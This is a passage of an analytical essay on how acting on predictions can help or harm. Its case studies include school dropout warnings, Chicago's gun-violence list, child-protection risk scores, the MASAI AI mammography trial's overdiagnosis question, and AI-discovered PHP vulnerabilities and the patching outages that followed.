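Another option is to choose whichever forecasts lead to the best results, even if they are inaccurate. Zezulka and Genin object that this turns a source of information into a way of steering people. Staff who noticed that the risk scores had been adjusted might stop trusting them, and officials who disagreed about the goal could not use the scores to resolve their disagreement.

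### Forecasting the result of each action

The remedy that Zezulka and Genin propose is to give two forecasts for each person, one for the outcome with treatment (Y¹) and one for the outcome without it (Y⁰). Statisticians call these potential outcomes. An ordinary forecast estimates a mixture of the two:

Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰

Here D is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, so an ordinary forecast includes a guess about what the doctors will do. "This patient is at high risk" could therefore mean that the patient will probably die whatever the doctors do, which is a reason to withhold a burdensome treatment, or that the patient will probably die unless they act, which is a reason to treat. Separate forecasts with and without treatment remove this ambiguity. For fast tumours the chance of survival is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, and for slow tumours it is 60% either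 way, so the doctors would know whom to treat.

The same approach might settle some political arguments. Suppose an employment office has too few places on its best training courses. Some officials want to give them to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think people at high risk are beyond help. Others want to give them to people at high risk, who need them most. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit the most from it. Both sides could therefore agree to give the places to high-risk workers, but an accurate risk score would not show who benefits most from the training.

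Estimating both outcomes is harder than making an ordinary forecast, because nobody can observe the same person with and without treatment. It depends on several further assumptions:

- People who had the treatment and people who did not must be comparable once the model has allowed for the recorded differences between them. If doctors gave radiotherapy to patients who looked stronger, and did not write this down, the treatment would seem more effective than it is.
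- The data must include both treated and untreated people of each type. The radiotherapy hospital could not meet this condition, since it had treated everyone and had no records of what happens without treatment.
- One person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Job training could fail this test if it helps one worker take a job that another would have got.
- The forecast must not change how well the treatment works. A doctor who expects a patient to recover might become complacent, for example, although Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small.

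A large randomised trial can meet the first two conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend estimating treatment effects, but stress that this requires either trials with detailed information about each patient or records with no important gaps. The estimates also cannot cover a treatment that nobody has tried. For these reasons, an ordinary forecast may sometimes be the better choice, especially if the people at highest risk also gain the most from treatment, as doctors expect with cholesterol drugs. The radiotherapy hospital wrongly assumed that the patients likely to live longest were the ones worth treating.

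### Whether a forecast that comes true because of the response is accurate

A sceptic might say that a self-fulfilling forecast is not really accurate, in which case the harm comes from an error after all. The retrained radiotherapy model is open to this objection. It gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, and 20% survive, but the forecast helped to bring about that result, so the result does not independently confirm it. The objection also applies to a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life support.

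Zezulka and Genin argue that accuracy becomes ambiguous in such cases. The 20% forecast is correct under the hospital's current policy, but wrong if taken to mean the patient's chances whatever the hospital does, since radiotherapy would double them. People who take the forecast as a reason to give up are making a mistake that comparing forecasts with outcomes will never reveal.

The original radiotherapy model is harder for the sceptic to explain. Its 40% forecast was correct before anyone acted on it, when the hospital was still treating everyone. The forecast was therefore accurate by an independent standard, yet acting on it led to 100 extra deaths. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people choose the best act given the information, and the forecast did not show the hospital which act was best.

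The philosophers of science Richard Rudner and Carl Hempel argued in the 1950s and 1960s that scientists should weigh the practical consequences of being wrong before they accept a hypothesis. Zezulka and Genin point out that this advice does not protect against a forecast that causes harm by coming true.

### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

An accurate forecast about people can be useless, if they do about as well as they would have without it, or harmful, if they do worse. A model could have the same accuracy score in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to study what happened to the people.

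Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores and family income, to predict who would finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.80.

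The system was good at ranking pupils, but its probabilities were too pessimistic, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, the system predicted a rate of around 35% for White pupils and 60% for non-White pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached these White pupils before the non-White pupils, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. The 45-point error for White pupils is far too large to be explained mainly by the warnings having helped pupils graduate.

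To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below a cut-off. These pupils had almost the same score but different labels, so any difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
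| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, as it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, so they do not show whether the system helped. The method covers only pupils near the cut-offs, and the pupils in most danger of dropping out were well below them. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

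If the warnings did little, a likely reason is that they did not show what would help. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave schools no firm guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. It is therefore hard to know whether schools did nothing or tried things that failed.

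Better forecasts might not have made much difference. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the state's data on each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts. They looked at the 11% of pupils whom each model ranked as most at risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. If extra help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce about as many extra graduates in either group, so the more accurate model would have no advantage. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it points to schoolwide responses, such as smaller classes, that a list of names does not. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools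 or districts would be "much more actionable".

### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In March 2013, police commanders in Chicago received a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. It came from a model that used arrest records to predict who would be killed. People scored higher if the police had arrested them alongside someone who later became a homicide victim, or alongside an associate of such a person. Police staff then adjusted the list using police intelligence.

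*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the programme's first year for the research organisation RAND. It did not test whether the model was valid, but a rough check is possible. A commentary by one of the evaluators, reposted by the AI Incident Database, reports that three of the 405 people murdered in the following year were on the list. This is 0.7% of the people listed, nearly 50 times the rate for the whole city. Three deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and young men with arrest records are already in more danger than most people. Still, the list probably identified people at unusual risk. But it left out 99% of the victims, so even perfect protection for everyone on it would have saved only three of the 405.

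The police had no clear plan for protecting the people on the list. Commanders got no specific guidance on what to do, and the list did not come up in 69% of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it, at home or when they happened to see them. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal scheme, in which the commander and someone from a charity visited people to warn them of the danger.

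The researchers compared the people on the list with a weighted group drawn from 17,754 others who had an arrest link to a homicide victim. Those on the list were just as likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, according to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. Across the city, murders fell by about four a month after the list came out. The researchers found similar drops when they reran the analysis with false start dates up to seven months earlier or later, so murders were already falling and the list probably did not cause the drop.

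The list therefore seems to have been useless for protecting the people on it. Whether it was harmful depends on the arrests. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, those officers treated a forecast that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect that person of shooting somebody else. Arresting a guilty person could protect others and arresting an innocent one is plainly harmful, but the arrest figures do not distinguish the two. Some of the difference in arrests may also have existed already, because people on the list still had higher risk scores than the comparison group after weighting, although the researchers adjusted for this.

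The arrests could also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The programme aimed to find people who would be involved in gun violence as either victims or perpetrators. Anyone who judged it by how many people on the list were later arrested for shootings would have been partly counting arrests that the list had led to.

According to Fortune (2016), Hollywood blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the programme than on the idea of predictive policing. This is plausible, since hardly anyone on the list was offered help. But it also means the study cannot show whether a better response to the same list would have saved lives.

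### Risk scores in child protection

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, workers have to decide whether to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in which workers had access to a risk-prediction tool for some of these decisions but not others. In a sample of 4,681, access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. The benefits were greatest for disadvantaged groups, and the agency also surveilled Black children less.

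Hospital admissions are a good measure because they do not depend on the agency's own judgement about which children are at risk. The trial is also much better evidence than the comparisons in Wisconsin and Chicago because access to the tool was random. However, serious injuries are rare, so the 29% figure may be based on a fairly small number of children.

The workers do not seem to have simply followed the scores. In an earlier draft of the study, workers with access to the tool investigated fewer high-risk families and more low-risk families than the control group did. Grimon and Mills found that the tool led workers to examine other information about the child more carefully. If that is why fewer children were hurt, an agency that automatically investigated every family with a high score might not get the same benefit, even with a more accurate tool.

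A second randomised study covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and there was no sign that racial disparities had widened. But the fall in reports is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that prompted the first report. Separation can also harm a child in ways that later maltreatment reports would not show.

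## Does AI cancer screening find dangerous disease or harmless disease?

Radiologists who use AI to read mammograms (breast X-rays) often find more cancers. The extra cancers may be harmless, or they may be dangerous and caught early. A pathologist will confirm both kinds as cancer, so a higher detection rate does not show which kind the AI helped find.

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large Swedish trial whose final results were published in January 2026. The results suggest that AI may have helped radiologists catch some aggressive cancers earlier. But most of the extra cancers found with AI were less aggressive or not yet invasive, and nobody knows how many of those would ever have caused harm.

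### How the MASAI trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported or standard screening. They left only 19 women out of the analysis. Most participants were aged 40 to 74 and had a mammogram every 18 months to two years. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain how the AI group differed:

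1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas, after first reading the image without them.
4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

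Radiologists still made every decision, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest group. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. Because most mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader, the total number of readings was 44% lower.

### What the extra cancers were

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what screening found in the whole trial. A cancer's grade describes how abnormal it looks under the microscope, and higher-grade cancers tend to be more aggressive.

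| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| – grade 1 / 2 / 3 | 100 / 128 / 35 | 67 / 118 / 29 |
| In situ cancers (not yet invasive) | 68 | 45 |
| – ductal, grade 1 / 2 / 3 | 3 / 29 / 32 | 3 / 20 / 20 |

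The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists in the AI group recalled 83 more women, found 76 more cancers and had only 7 more false positives. Almost all the additional recalls were therefore correct, which makes the trial an unusually good test of whether accurate findings help.

Hernström and colleagues argue that many of the extra cancers mattered. Screening with AI did not find more low-grade ductal cancers in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 of the 21 extra ductal cancers in situ were high-grade. They accept that the other nine, of intermediate grade, could add to overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening also found 16 triple-negative invasive cancers, an aggressive subtype, compared with 6 in the standard group.

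The grades of the invasive cancers are less reassuring, because 33 of the 53 extra ones were grade 1, the least aggressive. The paper's abstract states that low-grade in situ cancers did not increase, but not that low-grade invasive cancers increased by about half.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Doctors rarely find harmless cancers unless they look for them. Researchers can therefore learn more from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one and tend to be aggressive. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers they would otherwise miss, there should be fewer interval cancers.

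*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

The trial's main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. It succeeded, because the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It did not show superiority, since a difference as large as the one observed could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts but suggests more than the trial established. Still, matching two radiologists with little more than half the readings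 is useful where radiologists are scarce.

Some recent reviews do not cover the interval-cancer results, and any review that describes them as still awaited is out of date. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) was published in September, but its search ran only to the end of 2025, a month before the results came out.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But the gain in sensitivity is weak evidence of benefit because of how the researchers calculated it:

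sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity in the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in this formula. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or about 78%.

### Comparing the extra cancers with the fall in interval cancers

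Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening. Afterwards, there were 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Subtracting one from the other gives

1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women

So only about one in seven of the extra cancers is matched by one fewer interval cancer. The other 1.2 per 1,000, or about 65 women in the AI group, had a diagnosis that similar women in the standard group had not yet received. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 1.2 is 0.2 to 2.2 per 1,000.

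These women either had their cancer found early or were overdiagnosed. If all of them were overdiagnosed, their cancers would make up 19% of those that screening found in the AI group, in addition to any overdiagnosis that ordinary screening causes. If none were, AI brought all of their diagnoses forward, perhaps by several years.

Together, the 2025 and 2026 results show which types of cancer make up the excess. Luminal A is the invasive subtype with the best outlook. Its row includes a few cancers of unknown subtype.

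| Type of cancer | Found at screening (AI / standard) | Interval cancers (AI / standard) | Total (AI / standard) | Excess with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, other than luminal A | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 | 5 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unknown | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 | 34 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 | 26 |
| All | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 | 65 |

Radiologists with AI found 21 more of the more aggressive invasive cancers at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards. Early detection of dangerous disease should produce a near match like this, although the fall in later cancers from 59 to 43 could still be due to chance.

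The other two rows account for 60 of the 65 extra diagnoses. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* calls this pattern a "nagging worry about overdiagnosis", because AI found more cancers of these types without any later fall in interval cancers. However, any benefit from finding slow-growing cancers early would also take the longest to appear in the figures. A slow cancer found in 2021 might not have caused a lump until 2028, so two years of follow-up could not show whether finding it was useful.

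### What later screening rounds could show

Estimates of overdiagnosis based on excess cases depend on whether the standard group later catches up, which here would mean having about 65 more cancers than the AI group in later years. A gap that lasted for many years would be strong evidence of overdiagnosis, but a closed gap would be harder to interpret, because women in the standard group are still having mammograms, which could find the same harmless cancers a few years later. That is more likely if their radiologists also start using AI, as many Swedish regions have begun to do, according to Lund University. If the gap did close, researchers would need to separate cancers that caused symptoms from those found only by a mammogram.

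*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that searched the literature up to August 2026, covers three reports from the MASAI trial. None of them set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI-supported reading on either is unknown. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said the team plans to study the next screening round and the longer-term effect on advanced cancers (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

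### Other studies of AI in screening

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 had a mammogram that at least one radiologist read with AI support. Wang and colleagues report detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The groups also differed in breast density, with dense breasts in 36.4% of women in the AI group and 31.4% of the others. The result still suggests that AI can raise detection outside Sweden but, like the MASAI detection rate, does not show whether the extra cancers were dangerous.

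A British study provides more direct evidence that AI can find dangerous cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from the National Health Service, using 39 months of follow-up to identify the women who later developed cancer. The software detected 25% of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) on mammograms taken before the diagnosis. Few of those cancers can have been harmless, because they came to light without screening. But the study could not show whether radiologists would have acted on the software's output, or whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

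*AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that AI scores rise over successive mammograms in women who develop cancer and stay level in other women. This supports the idea that AI detects cancers at an early stage. It does not rule out overdiagnosis, because a woman diagnosed with a harmless cancer also counts as having developed cancer.

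AI raises a similar question in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancer. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI, compared with 40.4% of those examined without it. The increase was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and the trial did not measure cancer cases or deaths. Doctors can usually remove an adenoma during the same examination, so an unnecessary removal does less damage than unnecessary breast surgery. But finding more adenomas can lead to more frequent colonoscopies.

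### The case that AI will increase overdiagnosis

In 2019, the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and H. Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that AI could make overdiagnosis worse. Pathologists often disagree about whether a small patch of abnormal cells is cancer. They wrote that an algorithm would be more consistent, but that its diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" about which tumours will cause symptoms or death. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse*, which quotes them, adds that such tools might simply overdiagnose faster.

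The institute took MASAI's first results, which covered 80,000 women, as a sign that this was happening. It wrote that AI had found nearly double the number of in situ cancers, but the increase was 58%, with 60 found with AI and 38 without. In those results, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ. In the full trial, 23 of the 76 were, so nearly all the extra cancers among the last 26,000 women were invasive. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to use AI better by then, though chance could also explain the change.

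The full results weaken the argument about in situ disease but do not resolve the broader one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But that description fits both dangerous cancers caught early and slow cancers that would never have spread.

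Recent research on ordinary screening gives defenders of AI a better argument. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British study of more than 57,000 women that estimated that 3.7% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. In 2026 the Danish researcher Sisse Helle Njor and colleagues reanalysed the old randomised trials, allowing for follow-up time and later screening. They concluded that the extra cancers were compatible with less than 5% overdiagnosis, rather than the 30–50% in some earlier estimates (Хусаинов (2026), in *Гипердиагностика при маммографии встречается реже, чем считалось*).

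If these estimates are right, ordinary mammography finds few harmless cancers. But the estimates are averages over all the cancers that screening finds, and the extra cancers that AI finds, which radiologists would have missed, could include a much larger share of harmless ones. For example, if 5% of the 262 cancers in the standard group were harmless, that group would have about 13 harmless cancers. If the AI group had the same 13, and a third of its 65 unexplained cancers were also harmless, it would have about 35, or 10% of the cancers that screening found in that group.

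### Training AI on outcomes instead of labels

An AI system that could recognise harmless cancers might reduce overdiagnosis. Most systems cannot learn to do this because their training examples do not show which cancers would have stayed harmless. According to Lång and colleagues, Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers marked using biopsy results. A system trained on such labels learns to find what pathologists call cancer.

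Adamson and Welch proposed using AI to identify cases in which pathologists disagree about whether an abnormality is cancer. The software could tell a doctor that the diagnosis is uncertain instead of labelling every case "cancer" or "not cancer". This might make watching and waiting easier to justify. However, pathologists can all agree that a tumour is cancer without knowing whether it will ever do harm, so this would address only part of the problem.

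A more ambitious idea is to train the software on what later happened to the patient instead of on the pathologist's label. The physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer has argued more generally for training algorithms on patient outcomes instead of human judgements. But nearly all cancer patients are treated. If a woman has surgery and is alive 20 years later, her records do not show whether the surgery saved her. Software trained on many such cases could mistake a dangerous but curable cancer for a harmless one, much as the pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma.

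The data would therefore have to include cancers that nobody treated. The Lown Institute describes two sources that Australian researchers have suggested:

- Autopsies can reveal cancers in people who died of something else. These are clear examples of harmless disease, but developers would also need scans taken while the people were alive.
- Trials of watchful waiting follow patients who have a diagnosis but put off treatment. Doctors usually offer this only when a cancer looks low-risk, so the software would learn little about the rest.

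Interval cancers could supply examples of dangerous cancers, since a cancer that comes to light without screening is probably not harmless. Transpara's training data already included earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. But software cannot learn to tell dangerous cancers from harmless ones without enough confirmed examples of harmless ones.

### Looking for disease in scans taken for other reasons

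AI can also search for disease in a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason, which researchers call opportunistic screening. For example, a chest CT taken after a car crash also shows the lungs and the heart's arteries. A news item alongside Hall (2026), *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that US regulators cleared software in November 2026 that measures lung nodules on chest CT and calcium in the coronary arteries. Hospitals could run such software on existing scans without extra radiation or another visit.

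AI screening could greatly increase the number of incidental findings. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* reports that 20–40% of CT and MRI scans already have at least one, and that American hospitals performed more than 90 million CT scans in 2023. If software added a new finding to just 1% of those CT scans, doctors would have about 900,000 more findings a year to deal with. Slow-growing disease would be over-represented among them because it stays detectable for longer, an effect called length bias.

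Ordinary screening programmes have some protection against finding harmless disease. They invite people at an age when the disease is common enough to be worth finding and set rules for recalling them, and some are based on trials that measured deaths. When an AI tool checks a scan taken after a crash, the patient may be 30 years old and has not agreed to screening. The evidence for these tools is also thin. For example, commercial lung-nodule software lacks outcome studies.

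The balance probably depends on the finding. Calcium in the coronary arteries may lead to a discussion about cholesterol drugs, which a patient can stop taking. A lung nodule may lead to repeat scans, a biopsy or an operation like Casarella's. Judging each use of the software separately would therefore make sense, even when one scan can serve both.

### Risk scores for women with normal mammograms

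Some AI tools estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram on which radiologists saw nothing wrong. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm used one of these tools in the ScreenTrustMRI trial. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and rated 4,555 as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which one group was offered an MRI scan and the other continued with ordinary screening.

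The researchers counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall reports that over 27 months there were 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3 women compared with 17. This difference is better evidence than a higher detection rate, because finding a small harmless cancer would not improve the result.

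But the measure does not count the harm that MRI can cause. Wang and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of about 80 per 1,000 when women with extremely dense breasts have MRI as well as mammograms. MRI can also find harmless cancers. The Karolinska researchers say that longer follow-up is needed to find out whether the scans reduce deaths. Their software is not yet approved for clinical use.

American women can already buy a different AI risk score without a doctor's order. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) describes Clairity Breast, which estimates the chance of developing breast cancer within five years. The company Everlywell sells it for $249. A risk below 1.7% counts as average, and one above 3% as high. Customers are advised to discuss the result with their doctor, who may suggest more scans or preventive drugs.

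No study has shown a benefit to patients. The family doctor Kenny Lin, whom Schwitzer quotes, points out that trials of the preventive drugs tamoxifen and raloxifene found fewer breast cancer diagnoses but not fewer deaths. ScreenTrustMRI does not provide this evidence, because it tested different software and offered every woman in one group the same follow-up scan. A low score may also do harm if it leads a woman to skip her next mammogram, as the radiologist Debra Monticciolo warned.

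Clairity's developers trained their model on mammograms matched with whether each woman developed cancer over the next five years, but not with whether the cancer was dangerous. Welch told *The New York Times* that a more useful test would predict who is likely to die of breast cancer, because those are the women doctors could really help.

Predictions of a diagnosis can also be self-fulfilling. A woman with a high score may have extra MRI scans, which may find a harmless cancer that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The prediction would then count as correct, even though buying the test left her worse off.

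## Can institutions cope with the real software flaws that AI finds?

AI tools also search for hidden flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to steal data, take over a computer or shut it down, and exploitation means using a vulnerability in this way. The software's developers fix the flaw by writing a patch, which every organisation that runs the software then has to install. Installing a patch can break other parts of a system that relied on the software's old behaviour.

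In 2026 AI tools began to find real vulnerabilities faster than many organisations could comfortably patch them. At least one serious failure, at the US National Security Agency (NSA), followed patches for flaws that AI had helped to expose. But attackers used those flaws to break into networks, so leaving them unpatched would also have been dangerous.

### From made-up flaws to real ones

Curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, often complained about people reporting flaws that chatbots had made up, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. By that spring, Stenberg was saying that many of the reports were now good, but that there were so many they took up hours of each day.

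A software team can become busier when the reports it receives become more accurate. A developer only has to disprove a false report, but a correct one requires a fix, tests, a new release and an announcement, and then every user has to update.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find flaws before attackers did. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by May Anthropic was claiming 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. More than 150 had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline. The missing findings may include duplicates, mistakes and real flaws that haven't been fixed yet, but the totals don't show how many there are of each.

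The number of published flaws has also risen. Garrity counts 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 security flaws in October 2025 and a record of about 1,400 in October 2026. These figures do not show how many of the flaws AI found.

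A rich company can hire people to deal with the extra work. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Most free software projects have nothing like those resources.

### Two flaws in PHP

About 70% of the world's websites use the programming language PHP, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released patches for two critical flaws. In the first, if a request to a web server reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could trigger this to run their own code on the server without a password. The second flaw allowed a similar attack after a fatal error.

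The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024 while fixing another problem that outside auditors had found. Nobody could find a way for an attacker to use the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls this delay a structural failure.

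On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Calif had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw then became the foundation's top priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock and through weekends.

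In 2024 PHP's developers, like a doctor looking at a small lung nodule, knew that something was there but not whether it mattered. Two years later, researchers using AI showed that it did, because an attack would work. Security researchers can try an attack on a copy of PHP on a test machine, which doctors can't do with a nodule. A successful attempt proves that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would have carried it out.

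On 20 October, two days before the patches were due, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, and the developers brought the release forward. The FBI advised anyone who could not update immediately to take their website offline. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of sites that Wednesday, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). In Britain the prime minister's office warned that some limited services might be unavailable. Many government sites were working normally the next day. These shutdowns are clearer evidence of disruption from acting on AI-assisted findings than most of the outages that followed in November, because the people who ordered them gave the reason at the time.

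A week after the patches came out, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries. They compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

It is harder to tell whether those attacks would have happened if nobody had looked for the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the problem before attackers did. This fits the known dates, but an attacker who had found it earlier would have kept quiet. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon logged an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the leak, but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system. The attacker may have discovered the flaw alone or heard about it from one of the many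 people preparing the fix.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers released patches for seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete. Organisations that had hurried to patch in October had to patch again four weeks later. This resembles a medical cascade, except that the second step was plainly necessary.

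### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered technical failures in less than a week in mid-November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes most of them.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to patching AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden software defect, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic | None shown |
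| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network equipment problem during an upgrade | None shown |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Reported, from private briefings |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage | None shown |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None shown |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | None shown |
| 17 November | NSA | Maintenance, which officials linked to PHP patches | Strong for patching, partial for AI |

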